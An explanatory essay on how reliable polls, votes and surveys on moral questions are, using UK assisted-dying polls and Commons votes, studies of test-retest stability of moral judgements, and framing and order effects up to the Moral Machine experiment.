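# Polling and voting on moral questions: how reliable the results are, and what polling does to the values polled

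## What it means to aggregate moral judgements

A moral judgement is a person's answer to whether an act, rule or policy is right, wrong or permissible. Aggregating moral judgements means combining many people's answers into one result, such as a percentage, ranking or decision. Governments, campaigners and researchers often treat that result as what a population values. Social choice theory, the academic field that studies how to combine the answers, goes back to Condorcet in eighteenth-century France. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's subject as the aggregation of possibly conflicting preferences into a compromise.

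Opinion surveys are the most familiar source of aggregate moral judgements, but the results of referendums and citizens' juries can carry more weight. New Zealand's voters approved an assisted-dying law in a 2020 referendum. In Jersey, a public petition led to a citizens' jury, a small group of residents who study a question and then make recommendations. The jury recommended in 2021 permitting assisted dying in specific circumstances, and the island's parliament approved a law in February 2026, according to the Institute for Government's *What has happened to the assisted dying bill?* A newer proposal is to base the behaviour of AI systems on a population's combined values. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, gives three motives: designers may not want to impose their own values on others, may prefer to leave ethics to society, or may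 expect better results from many views than from a few. Baum found few such systems in operation outside research. Two years later, Bachmann and colleagues still describe a small number of people making most of the consequential design choices, but they also point to trials of "alignment assemblies", in which members of the public deliberate about how AI should behave.

### One question, from the asking to the asking again

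Between February 2024 and September 2026, British institutions asked several national samples, a citizens' jury and, three times, the House of Commons some version of the same question: should the law let a doctor help a terminally ill patient to die? This makes the question a convenient case for seeing how individual answers are turned into a collective result.

Someone first has to decide whom to ask. A person has standing if their judgement counts towards the result. For *2 in 3 Britons support legalisation of assisted dying in principle* (2026), Ipsos interviewed 1,133 British adults aged 16 to 75 online at the end of August 2026. People over 75 therefore had no say in the figure, although the question is more immediate for many of them than for a student. When the Commons voted eleven days after the poll closed, only MPs had standing.

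Assisted dying also has no single level of support, because support depends on the case the question describes. Ipsos described a scheme in which two doctors confirm that an adult of sound mind has six months or less to live, a panel reviews the case, and the patient self-administers the medicine. Of those interviewed, 68% thought a doctor should be able to prescribe the medicine on these terms. When Ipsos asked about patients who are not terminally ill but suffer unbearable mental or emotional distress, 31% were in favour and 43% against.

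An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns the answers into a number. The tables in Ipsos' *Assisted Dying* (2026), from a poll that March, show 31% of respondents strongly supporting the bill then before Parliament and 34% tending to support it, which Ipsos added together to make 65%. Another 14% opposed it, and the rest were neutral or gave no view. A newspaper could truthfully report that 65% of adults supported the bill, or that 83% of those who took a side did. Ipsos also weighted the answers to count underrepresented groups for more, so its 352 respondents aged 55 to 75 counted as 374. These choices are legitimate and unavoidable, but each one affects the figure.

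The result is then published or used to make a decision. The Commons combined its answers by simple majority and rejected the bill by 286 votes to 270, according to The Straits Times' *UK lawmakers throw out Bill to legalise assisted dying*. When someone later asks the question again, the people answering may have read about the earlier results.

Baum calls the choices at the first three steps standing, measurement and aggregation, and points out that nobody can settle them by consulting the population's values, because these choices determine what those values turn out to be. For example, before a vote can be held on whether 16-year-olds count, someone has to decide whether 16-year-olds may vote on it.

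### Polls, votes and consensus

A poll collects answers from a selected group to estimate what a larger population thinks, and it binds nobody. A vote is a count under a rule fixed in advance, and the count itself usually settles something. The two can overlap. According to Independent Nurse's *Citizens' jury calls for legalising assisted dying*, the citizens' jury that deliberated in England in 2024 voted 20 to 7 for a change in the law, with one member undecided. The jury's vote had no legal force.

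People use the word "consensus" for at least three kinds of agreement beyond a bare majority. One is a supermajority, such as two thirds. By that standard Ipsos' 68% in August was a consensus and its 65% in March was not, though chance alone could produce a gap of that size between two samples. Another is agreement in every major group, and the British figures fall well short of that. A September 2024 survey in England by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent research centre that had also commissioned the jury, found that 82% of people with no religion and 30% of Muslims supported a change in the law. The strictest is a text that every participant accepts, and even the jury did not agree on one.

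### Three senses of "reliable"

People who call a poll on a moral question reliable may mean that it is *repeatable* (it would give the same result if someone ran it again), *faithful* (it accurately reports what people think) or *correct* (the answer it gives is morally right). A result can have any one of these properties without the others.

Repeatability is the easiest to check. Ipsos discovered that its March poll had wrongly described one safeguard as High Court approval of each case, when a parliamentary committee had replaced the court with an expert panel. It corrected the description and polled a fresh sample about a week later. According to Ipsos' *65% of respondents either strongly support or tend to support* (2026), support was again 65%, and opposition was 15%, up from 14%. If the second poll's 1,111 respondents had been a random sample of the population, the figure would fall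 within about three points of the true value 19 times in 20. The sample was not quite random, because Ipsos filled quotas by age, gender, region and working status from people it could reach online. The three-point margin also excludes any error that both polls share. If people who answer online surveys differ from people who do not, both polls will be wrong in the same way.

The agreement between the two polls is weaker evidence than it seems that the 65% faithfully represents the public's judgement on the bill, because we can't tell from the polls why they agree. The public may have thought a panel as good a safeguard as a judge. Or many respondents may not have considered that line of the description, in which case the figure reflects a general attitude to assisted dying rather than a judgement on the bill.

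A simpler threat to faithfulness is that respondents may not mean what the pollster means. In February 2024, researchers for Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Exploring public views on assisted dying* (2024) asked 2,031 people in England which of seven descriptions counted as assisted dying. Most recognised the right ones. But 39% also thought that withdrawing life support from a patient who cannot survive without it was assisted dying, and 28% thought the same of a dying patient's refusal of life-prolonging treatment. Both are already lawful in England. If a pollster asked only "Do you support assisted dying?", with no definition, and got 70% every year for a decade, the result would be repeatable, but an unknown share of that support would be for things doctors already do. The Nuffield Council avoided this by defining the term before asking for an opinion, and found 69% in favour. Çiftçi,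 in *Counterfeit Consensus*, a paper from the Anscombe Bioethics Centre, takes the confusion as a sign that British support is more ambivalent than the headlines suggest. That seems a fair criticism of polls that leave the term undefined, but less fair of polls that explain it.

The opposite failure is also possible, when each count accurately records how people voted on the day but the result does not repeat. The Commons voted for the assisted dying bill by 330 to 275 in November 2024 and, as BBC News' *MPs back assisted dying bill in historic Commons vote* reported, by 314 to 291 in June 2025. In September 2026 it rejected an identical bill.

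These votes also show why correctness is a separate matter. Suppose the question whether this bill ought to be law has a correct answer, and that nothing relevant changed between June 2025 and September 2026. Then the Commons was wrong in one of these votes, however carefully the tellers counted. Calling a result correct or mistaken in this sense assumes that moral questions have correct answers that do not simply consist in what the majority says. Many philosophers think they do. Others hold that moral judgements express attitudes and do not describe facts, in which case there may be nothing for a vote to get right. Still others hold that what is right for a society depends on what its members accept, which would make a faithful poll close to correct by definition. Even someone confident that correct answers exist needs a further reason to expect majorities to find them. The best-known attempt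 to give one is the Condorcet jury theorem, which states conditions under which individual errors cancel out in a large group.

But much of the case for voting on moral questions does not depend on any of this. The law has to settle a question one way for everybody. A person may think that an equal say is the fair way to choose, or that the losing side has more reason to accept a decision it had a part in, without believing that the majority has discovered the right answer. These claims about fairness and legitimacy require an accurate count, since people whose views are misrecorded have little say, but they do not require the outcome to be true. One of Baum's three motives for giving AI systems a population's values, reluctance to impose one's own, is also about fairness and legitimacy. Another, the expectation of better results, requires some standard for judging results. Appealing to fairness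 still involves moral commitments, because somebody has to judge that equal weight for each person is fair and decide who counts as a person.

### Stable people and stable totals

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics ran its second survey seven months after the first. The share of respondents who had recently come across the subject had risen from 59% to 82%, but support had barely changed through months of heavy publicity, going from 69% to 70%. The Council reasonably called this stability notable, although the wording of the question had changed a little.

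However, this shows only that the total was stable. The two surveys drew separate samples, so they cannot show whether any particular person gave the same answer in February and in September. If seventy people in a group of a hundred are in favour, and fifteen supporters and fifteen opponents then switch sides, the total is still seventy even though thirty people have changed their answer. Only asking the same people more than once can show whether individuals hold steady.

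Parliament publishes how each member votes, so we can see some of the individual changes that a net figure hides. The majority for the bill fell from 55 to 23 between the votes of 2024 and 2025. *A Matter of Life and Death* (2025), a commentary by the law firm CMS, counts 24 MPs who moved to opposing it. The vote against rose by only 16, so at least eight earlier opponents must have switched, stayed away or left the House.

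A total can also change when hardly anyone has changed their mind. The bill passed in 2025 with 291 votes against it and failed in 2026 with 286 against, because the vote in favour fell by 44. Nugent (2026), in *UK End of Life Bill falls*, attributes the result mainly to Labour MPs who did not vote, whose number rose from about twenty on each earlier occasion to more than fifty. Some of them had presumably developed doubts, so this is not a pure case, but it shows that a decision can reverse without the winning side gaining any votes.

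Even when a person really does change an answer, that need not count against the person or the procedure. An MP might back the bill because a judge would review each case, then oppose it when the panel replaces the judge. Her answer changed because the bill did, and she could say so. New evidence or a good argument can have the same effect. A change is arbitrary if someone's answer flips because a different question came first or because the interviewer offered the options in another order. Neither has any bearing on whether assisted dying is right, and the person would probably disown the change if told its cause. A count of how many people changed their answers doesn't distinguish arbitrary changes from reasoned ones.

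In the Nuffield Council's second survey, 14% of people opposed a change in the law in general. When the researchers described particular patients and circumstances, between 16% and 20% of those opponents said that the law should allow an assisted death in the case described. They may have discovered something about their own view that the abstract question had missed, or they may have responded to a sympathetic description. It can be hard to separate these explanations even when the details of the survey are known. The group amounts to only two or three people in every hundred surveyed, but a larger group's answers would be just as hard to interpret.

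### Manipulation and capture

Baum uses "manipulation" for any action, underhand or not, that shifts the aggregate result towards what the actor wants. This broad definition is convenient because it postpones the argument about which actions are acceptable. It covers a pollster's loaded question and a false message about the date of a vote. It also covers an honest campaign, a philosophy lecture and the movement that won women the vote, all of which Baum thinks can be good. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, evidently saw how little it can take to shift a result, and sat out the September vote so as not to "unduly influence the debate". Baum then sorts manipulations by the step at which they act.

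Respondents too can give strategic answers, misstating their views to move the result. When Ipsos asked about money for end-of-life care in August 2026, 34% said that assisted dying should become legal only alongside more state funding for such care, and 30% said that it should become legal regardless. Someone who privately held the second view might have chosen the first option to put pressure on the Treasury. We can't tell from the data how many people, if any, did this.

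Capture is a group's lasting control of the aggregate result, out of proportion to its share of the population, which goes beyond a successful manipulation. A group might achieve it, for instance, by permanently controlling who gets asked or what the options are. Baum's clearest political example is electoral authoritarianism, where a government holds elections but rigs them thoroughly enough to stay in office. A mismatch between polls and decisions is not enough to establish capture. Dignity in Dying, the campaign group that published *Public opinion on assisted dying*, commissioned a model-based poll in 2024 that estimated a majority for changing the law in every constituency in Great Britain, and two years later the Commons voted the bill down. But the MPs were judging a particular bill with particular safeguards, and voters can replace them. Steady results would not rule capture out either,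 since a group that controls the process can produce the same answer every time.

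## Whether a person gives the same moral answer twice

The British pollsters drew a new sample each time, but Wolfe, Fairclough and colleagues interviewed the same Americans twice by telephone, six to twelve months apart, for *Stability of Attitudes Regarding Physician-Assisted Suicide and Euthanasia* (1999). They reached 111 cancer patients, 158 members of the public and 324 cancer doctors both times. The interviewers described people with terminal cancer, including one in constant pain and one who worried about being a burden on the family, and asked whether it would be all right for a doctor to prescribe drugs for a fatal overdose.

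Among the public, acceptance in the case of the patient who feared being a burden rose from 36% to 43% between the two rounds. 15% of people moved to acceptance and 8% moved away from it, so nearly a quarter changed their answer. In the case of constant pain, 71% of the patients surveyed accepted an overdose in both rounds, but about a fifth of the patients and public combined changed their answer.

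Across all groups and cases, between 69% and 95% of people gave a stable answer. The higher figures are less impressive where almost everyone gave the same answer to begin with. For example, only 5% of the doctors initially accepted a lethal injection for a patient who found life meaningless, and the rest only had to keep objecting to count as stable.

Half a year is also long enough for people to learn something, fall ill or watch a relative die. Researchers ask again within days if they want to know how much answers vary when nothing relevant has happened.

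### Answers a week apart

*The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* (Luttrell and Togans, 2020) starts from the observation that people's attitudes tend to survive a direct challenge when they see a moral basis for them. This gives some reason to expect moral answers to hold steady, but a person who stands firm in an argument may still answer the same hard case differently the second time.

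In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 participants, nearly all British, six sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. Six to eight days later they rated the same acts again, with only the characters' names changed.

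On average, 49% of ratings changed. Many of these changes were small, but 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, switching from saying the agent should act to saying the agent should not, or the reverse. This share ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. About another 11% of ratings moved to or from "neither". The ratings that crossed the midpoint moved an average of 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale, so most of them were not small shifts.

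Psychologists usually summarise such data as test-retest reliability, the correlation between first and second answers. It is 1 if the two sets of answers line up perfectly, and 0 if the first set doesn't help predict the second. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's average was 0.66, a little under the 0.70 that many psychologists treat as adequate by convention. The correlation depends on how much people differ from each other as well as on how much each person changes. The dilemma with the fewest reversals (8%) had a correlation of only 0.61, probably because most people's first answers to it were similar. The share of reversals is easier to interpret for someone who wants to know how far to trust a single answer.

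In an earlier study, *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues gave 122 adults five yes-or-no dilemmas twice, at least eight days apart, and also found a correlation of 0.66. They took this as evidence of strong consistency, whereas Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong think their own result should worry moral philosophers, who often use judgements about cases as data. But Helzer and colleagues averaged each person's five answers and then correlated the averages, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated the ratings of each dilemma separately and then averaged the six correlations. An average of several answers should be steadier than any one of them, so the match is a weaker replication than it appears.

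The evidence so far suggests that ordinary moral opinions are no steadier than answers to dilemmas about killing one person to save five. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collected the correlations that other researchers had reported for moral questionnaires, which ranged from 0.44, for an interview that measures a person's level of moral reasoning, to 0.82, for a set of questions about purity. One widely used questionnaire, which asks people how far they agree with short general statements about right and wrong, produced correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 for one team and 0.46 to 0.75 for another. These studies are hard to compare because they used different scales and intervals. But Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared dilemmas with items from two moral questionnaires in a single study and found the answers about equally stable.

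### From changed answers to an error rate

If two answers conflict, at most one of them gives the person's settled view. A simple model turns the share of conflicting pairs into an error rate for a single answer. Suppose that everyone has a settled yes or no on a question, and that on each occasion a person gives the opposite answer by chance with probability *e*. Two answers differ when exactly one of them is reversed. The first is reversed and the second is not with probability *e*(1 − *e*), and the other way round has the same probability, so

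P(the two answers differ) = 2*e*(1 − *e*).

Setting this equal to 0.14 and solving gives *e* = (1 − √0.72)/2, or about 7.6%. On this model, a single answer misstates the person's view about one time in thirteen, even though two answers a week apart conflict one time in seven. The value of *e* is about 4% for the dilemma with the most consistent answers and about 11% for the one with the least consistent.

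The model doesn't allow for "neither" as an answer, although many ratings moved onto or off the midpoint. It gives everyone the same error rate, though some people may never waver and others may be guessing. It treats the two occasions as independent, but a person who remembers last week's answer may repeat it to be consistent, in which case the true error rate is higher than 7.6%. It also misses cases where a person misreads the question the same way both times. Finally, it assumes that nobody changed their mind for a reason and that everyone started with a settled view, and both assumptions are disputed.

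### Clear cases and close calls

Two answers give only a rough idea of how steady a particular person is. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, therefore asked the same people up to ten times in two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional kidney patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. The descriptions included features such as the years of life each patient would gain and how long each had waited. Six pairs came up in every session, with the patients and their features rearranged so that people would be less likely to recognise them.

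The researchers measured response stability, which is how often a person gives their more frequent answer when shown the same pair repeatedly. Someone who chooses the same patient eight times out of ten is 80% stable, and the lowest possible score is 50%. Stability was 99% or higher on pairs where nearly everyone favoured the same patient. It was between 86% and 90% on pairs that divided people, so 10 to 14% of those answers went against the person's usual choice. (The paper's abstract gives 10 to 18%, but the results for individual pairs stay within the narrower range.) The samples were small, with 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. Only five of the 52 were fully consistent on all six repeated pairs.

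*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by several of the same researchers, found much the same. It recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three. Sessions were about 45 hours apart, according to the appendix, and each of six repeated pairs of patients appeared twice per session. People went against their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, most often when some features favoured one patient and some favoured the other.

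These percentages are not directly comparable with the 14% from the dilemmas because they measure different things. The dilemma figure is the share of *pairs* of answers that conflict. The kidney figures are the share of *single* answers that differ from the person's usual answer, which is closer to *e*. For a kidney choice with 86% stability in Boerstler and colleagues' second study, about a fifth of all pairs of answers from the same person would conflict, given how much people varied. So the hard kidney choices were less stable than the average dilemma. Response stability also overstates consistency when people see a question only a few times. Someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would seem 66% stable on average, because one side usually comes up more than three times.

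People's wavering on the hard pairs seems to have less to do with carelessness than with how close the call is. Boerstler and colleagues estimated from each person's choices how much weight he or she gave to each feature, then added up the weights to score each patient. The closer the two scores, the less stable the person's answers. In their second study, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. People also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, by more than four seconds on average for one of the pairs.

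One explanation for this is indifference. If you think two patients have equally good claims, you may pick one on Monday and the other on Thursday without changing your view. Boerstler and colleagues accept that this may account for some of the instability in their data, since they did not let people call a tie. Indifference is a less convincing explanation for the changed answers to the dilemmas, where participants could choose "neither" and many instead jumped several points from one side of that option to the other.

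### Changes in how people decide

Repeated questions reveal only changes in the answers to those questions. A person might answer all six repeated pairs consistently and still come to care less about, say, a patient's drinking. To detect such changes, Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 choices in each session, then used every model to predict choices on 10,000 random pairs of patients. They defined model stability as the agreement between the predictions from two sessions, corrected for chance. It equals (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *p* is the share of pairs on which the two models predict the same choice and *c* is the share expected by chance. Two models that agree on 80% of pairs when chance would produce 50% score 0.6.

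Models of the same person from different sessions can disagree even if the person hasn't changed, because a model fitted to 60 choices is only an approximation. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by simulating people who followed a fixed rule without error. Models of the same simulated person from different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs. For real participants in the second study, the figure was 80%, which suggests some real inconsistency. Models of two different participants agreed on 73%. Boerstler and colleagues find it surprising that people agreed with themselves so little more than with strangers. The gap may be larger than it looks, because they used all of a person's sessions to build the models for comparing strangers but only one session for each model comparing people with themselves, and more data gives a better fit.

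Keswani and colleagues found that agreement between sessions fell as the gap between them grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). This looks like genuine drift in how people decide, because fitting error should be about the same whether two sessions are two days apart or eight. People with steady answers tended to rely more and more on the feature that mattered most to them, while those who were unsteady on both measures kept using many features and changing the weight they gave to each.

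People who give inconsistent answers are hard to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model for each person, as a designer might do to build an AI system that allocates kidneys the way that person would. The models' error rate on new choices was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The gap was 5 points for a single language model trained on everyone's answers. Some of this error is unavoidable, because if a person reverses 15% of their answers by chance, even a perfect description of their values will get 15% wrong. But in three of four tests, errors for the least stable group also grew as time passed after training, which pure chance would not produce.

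### Second thoughts

None of this would matter much if people were changing their answers because they had thought of something new. To find out whether they were, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited their participants back for a third round, and 241 gave usable answers. A person persuaded by a reason should normally give the second answer again. If answers reverse by chance, someone whose first two answers conflict has slipped once, and the slip is equally likely to have been in either answer. The chance that the third answer will conflict with the second is therefore one half. For someone whose first two answers agree, the chance is only about 8%, taking *e* as 7.6%.

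The changes looked more like chance than persuasion. People whose answers crossed the midpoint of the scale from the first round to the second had about five times the odds of crossing it from the second to the third as people whose answers had not. Enjoyment of hard thinking and willingness to consider contrary evidence did little to predict who would change.

The researchers also asked people whether they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them between rounds. Nearly half said they had, but only 16% said that this had changed their mind about any of them, and those people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. This test is the weakest of the three. People are often wrong about why they changed an answer, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge. The questions also covered only thinking done outside the study, so someone who reconsidered while answering the second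 survey would have had nothing to report. But that person should have kept the new answer in the third round, and on the whole people didn't.

Over longer periods, there is better evidence that changes in people's answers are not just chance. In the assisted-dying interviews, chance reversals would have left the totals roughly unchanged, but the share of cancer doctors who accepted an overdose for a patient in constant pain fell from 46% to 31%, and the share who accepted a lethal injection fell from 23% to 5%. These figures don't show whether the doctors had good reasons for changing their minds. They may have learned from cases, followed a change of mood in their profession, or reacted to the first interview itself. *A Longitudinal Study of Attitudes Toward Physician-Assisted Suicide and Euthanasia* found a trend away from support for legalisation among patients with incurable cancer, who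 had more reason than most to think about the question, but only 24 of them answered more than once.

Keswani and colleagues face the same difficulty with the people who simplified their decisions. Making many choices may have helped these people work out what they cared about, in which case their later answers are the better guide to their values. Or they may have tired of reading about eight features, which would make their earlier answers the better guide. The choices look the same in both cases, and the researchers conclude that telling the cases apart requires asking people for their reasons as well.

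### Whether there is a settled view to find

Political scientists have argued for decades about what unstable survey answers mean. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Philip Converse (1964) compared the answers the same Americans gave in interviews in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues the correlation between answers was low, and about as low over two years as over four. If people had been gradually changing their minds, answers four years apart should have differed more than answers two years apart. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions, while many of the others had none and answered more or less at random. He later called these answers "non-attitudes".

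The moral dilemmas allow a rough test of this idea. If 28% of people tossed a coin on every dilemma and the other 72% always gave the same answer, 14% of answers would reverse, which is the rate Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found. About 72% of people would then have no reversals, and about 18% would reverse on three or more of the six dilemmas, but the actual figures were 46% and 5%. If everyone were equally likely to reverse, the figures would be about 40% and 4%, which is much closer. So there does not seem to be a large class of people with no moral views. Converse could still be right, because he was writing about particular issues, and a person could have a firm view on one dilemma and none on the next.

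John Zaller and Stanley Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argued instead that most people have many opinions on an issue, some of them conflicting, and answer from whichever come to mind. Someone who watched a parent die in pain, but fears that disabled people will feel pressed to end their lives, has strong reasons both for and against assisted dying. Which she thinks of first may depend on recent news or, as framing experiments show, on the wording of the question. The kidney studies fit this account rather well. People almost always gave the same answer on clear cases, but they thought longer and wavered when the considerations were nearly balanced, whereas people without any view would have had little reason to slow down.

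Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, attribute more of the inconsistency to the questions. Any single survey question measures an attitude imprecisely, because people misread it or find that none of the options fits. When Ansolabehere and colleagues averaged many questions on the same broad subject, including moral issues, much of this error cancelled out and people's positions proved stable. If *k* questions measure the same attitude with independent errors, and each has reliability *r*, their average has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The average of ten questions with a reliability of 0.4 each would therefore have a reliability of 0.87. Helzer and colleagues report something similar for moral judgement. In two further studies, people judged 32 cases each, and their combined decisions were almost perfectly consistent.

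This is a good reply to the claim that most people have no attitudes. It is less effective against Zaller and Feldman, because a person who draws on the same mixture of considerations every time will also have a stable average. On Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder's account, a person has a true answer and *e* is the chance that a response misses it, but on Zaller and Feldman's, someone who is torn may have no such answer. Suppose a woman's considerations lead her to support assisted dying seven times out of ten. Asking her ten times would give a good estimate of that proportion, but in a referendum she votes only once, yes or no.

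## How wording, order and answer options change the result

If people who are torn answer from whatever comes to mind, a pollster can change the result by changing what the question brings to mind. The American polling company Gallup has long asked about assisted dying in two ways. One question is whether the law should allow doctors to end an incurably ill patient's life "by some painless means" if the patient and the family request it. The other is whether the law should allow doctors to help an incurably ill patient in severe pain to "commit suicide". Gallup puts each question to a random half of its sample, a method called a split ballot. The two halves should hold similar views, so a large gap between their answers must come from the questions.

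Gallup (2005) found 75% support with the first wording and 58% with the second. In 2013 the figures were 70% and 51%. The margins of sampling error for the two half-samples that year were 5 and 4 points, so the margin for the difference was about 6 (√(5² + 4²) ≈ 6.4), and chance cannot account for the 19-point gap. Yi, in *Most Americans Favor Legal Euthanasia*, reports 71% and 66% for 2024, which narrows the gap to 5 points. If the half-samples were about as large as in 2013, chance alone could produce a gap that small.

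The trend in opinion also depends on which of the two questions is asked. Support for helping a patient "commit suicide" fell from 68% in 2001 to 51% in 2013, dropping 23 points among Republicans and 11 among Democrats, then rose to 58% in 2014, as Gallup reported. Support for ending life "by some painless means" stayed at roughly two thirds or more throughout.

Part of the gap reflects differences in what the two questions describe, not just how they are framed. The "suicide" question mentions severe pain, while the other mentions the family. Gallup also points out that in euthanasia someone else gives the drug, whereas in doctor-assisted suicide the patient takes it. But some of these differences should increase support in the "suicide" question. Severe pain makes a stronger case for helping, and the cancer doctors interviewed in the 1990s were much more willing to accept prescribing an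 overdose than giving a lethal injection. So the word "suicide" probably explains much of the gap. In the 2013 poll, only 16% of Americans called suicide morally acceptable. Gallup has no version that changes only this word, however, so its exact effect is unknown.

Even that version might not settle the matter, because calling the difference mere wording means taking a side in the moral argument. An opponent may think "suicide" names what makes the act wrong, while a supporter may think it misdescribes someone who is already dying.

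This makes loaded questions hard to police. A writer in First Things' *Gallup Poll on Assisted Suicide Shows How Language Affects Results* complains that the "painless means" question doesn't mention suffering and would cover any incurable disease, including arthritis and diabetes. A researcher quoted in Catholic World Report's *American support for euthanasia based on ‘false dichotomy,’ Catholic researcher says* (2024) objects to the assumption that people must choose between a painful death and a painless one. Campaigners on the other side could as easily object to "commit suicide". Loaded questions are an easy way to manipulate a poll, since the pollster can still draw a good sample and count every answer honestly. In 2013 a campaign that paid for both versions could have chosen which to publish from results 19 points apart. It could have claimed either a consensus, by the two-thirds standard,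 or an almost evenly split public.

Asking whether something should be legal can also get different answers from asking whether it is moral. Yi reports that 53% of Americans in 2024 called doctor-assisted suicide morally acceptable, 13 points fewer than would legalise it. Some people evidently think the law should permit things they don't approve of.

### The question that came before

Changing the order of two questions doesn't change their wording, so it gives a cleaner test than Gallup's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. In one, someone flips a switch that diverts the boxcar towards one person. In the other, someone pushes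 a man into its path or, in a version that half of the participants saw, drops him there through a trapdoor.

The share of people who rated the switch and the push as morally equal was 24% when the switch came first and 45% when the push came first. Most of the change was in ratings of the switch. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), its average rating was 3.2 when people saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second, which moved it from the good side of neutral to the bad side. People who have just condemned the push may feel obliged to judge the switch the same way, but few who have approved of the switch feel obliged to approve of pushing a man to his death.

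*The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of such experiments, reports that order effects make people's later judgements stricter but not more lenient. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results only partly fit this, because people rated the push and the trapdoor slightly less harshly when they came second, by 0.3 and 0.5 points. The results better fit the review's other generalisation, that order changes judgements of marginal cases but not of clear ones. This also matches what happened when people considered the same kidney patients repeatedly.

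Expertise made no detectable difference to the effect of order. Among philosophers who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases as equal in one order and 56% in the other. That shift was larger than among other philosophers, although the difference between the groups could be chance. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on these cases were no less affected by order. Half of all participants were told to think about other versions of each case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long, but order affected them just as much. In an earlier experiment that included 1,389 people from outside universities, Schwitzgebel and Cushman had also found philosophers no less susceptible than anyone else.

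The same participants then considered a disaster expected to kill hundreds of people. In one version, with 800 lives at risk, they could save 200 for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. Among philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the options said how many would "die", but 32% did when the options said how many would "be saved". Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Some psychologists defend these answers as rational because people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second disaster people judged. In fact, answers to the second disaster were closer to those people gave for the first under the opposite wording.

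It is less clear whether order also changes the general principles people accept. In the earlier experiment, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect (that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect) when they saw the side-effect cases first, and 46% when they saw the other cases first. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, so the effect had disappeared.

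### Rating, choosing and matching

Pollsters also have to decide whether to ask people to rate each of two policies, choose between them, or say how large a benefit would make one as good as the other. *Procedure invariance* is the principle that equivalent ways of asking should produce the same ranking. Someone who ranks policy A above policy B by one method should not rank B above A by another.

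Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, found violations of this principle in six studies with 719 people. They compared killing one person directly to save many others with killing one person indirectly to save only a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they judged each act by itself, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they saw the two together. A likely reason is that the number of lives saved is hard to judge without another number to compare it with, while the directness of a killing is vivid on its own.

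The ranking also depended on the task. In a matching task, people typically fill in the value that would make two options equal. Landy and colleagues found that direct killing ranked as the better act more often in matching than when people chose between the acts or rated them. Both kinds of reversal also appeared when the same people did more than one task, and reversals between tasks were associated with a tendency to trust intuition.

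Judging the acts together may be the better method when the options are rivals, because it gives people a comparison they lack when they see one act alone. But governments often put forward one policy at a time, and a public that would prefer one of two policies when it sees them side by side may respond more favorably to the other when they are proposed a year apart.

A poll with only two answer options can miss a shift in opinion that is too small to change people's answers. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 19 papers on what happens when people read moral dilemmas in a foreign language. On average, people became slightly more willing to sacrifice one person for several. In dilemmas where the harm is impersonal, this effect appeared when people answered on a scale with several points, but not when they had only two answers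 to choose from.

### The Moral Machine

An answer format can also leave out the answer most people would give. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported the results of an online game about self-driving cars. Each session presented 13 unavoidable accidents. For each one, the player clicked on the preferable of two outcomes, one if the car stayed on course and one if it swerved. The scenarios varied nine factors, including how many would die, whether they were humans or pets, and their age, sex, fitness and social status. More than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made nearly 40 million decisions.

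Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, which estimates how much each factor affects people's choices by averaging over all the others. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Being young rather than old raised a character's chance of being spared by 49 percentage points, so players spared the younger side about three times in four. They had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of high status. In 2017, a German ethics commission had proposed that cars should make no distinction by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warned of a strong backlash when a car first sacrificed children under such a rule, though they did not say that governments must follow the players' preferences.

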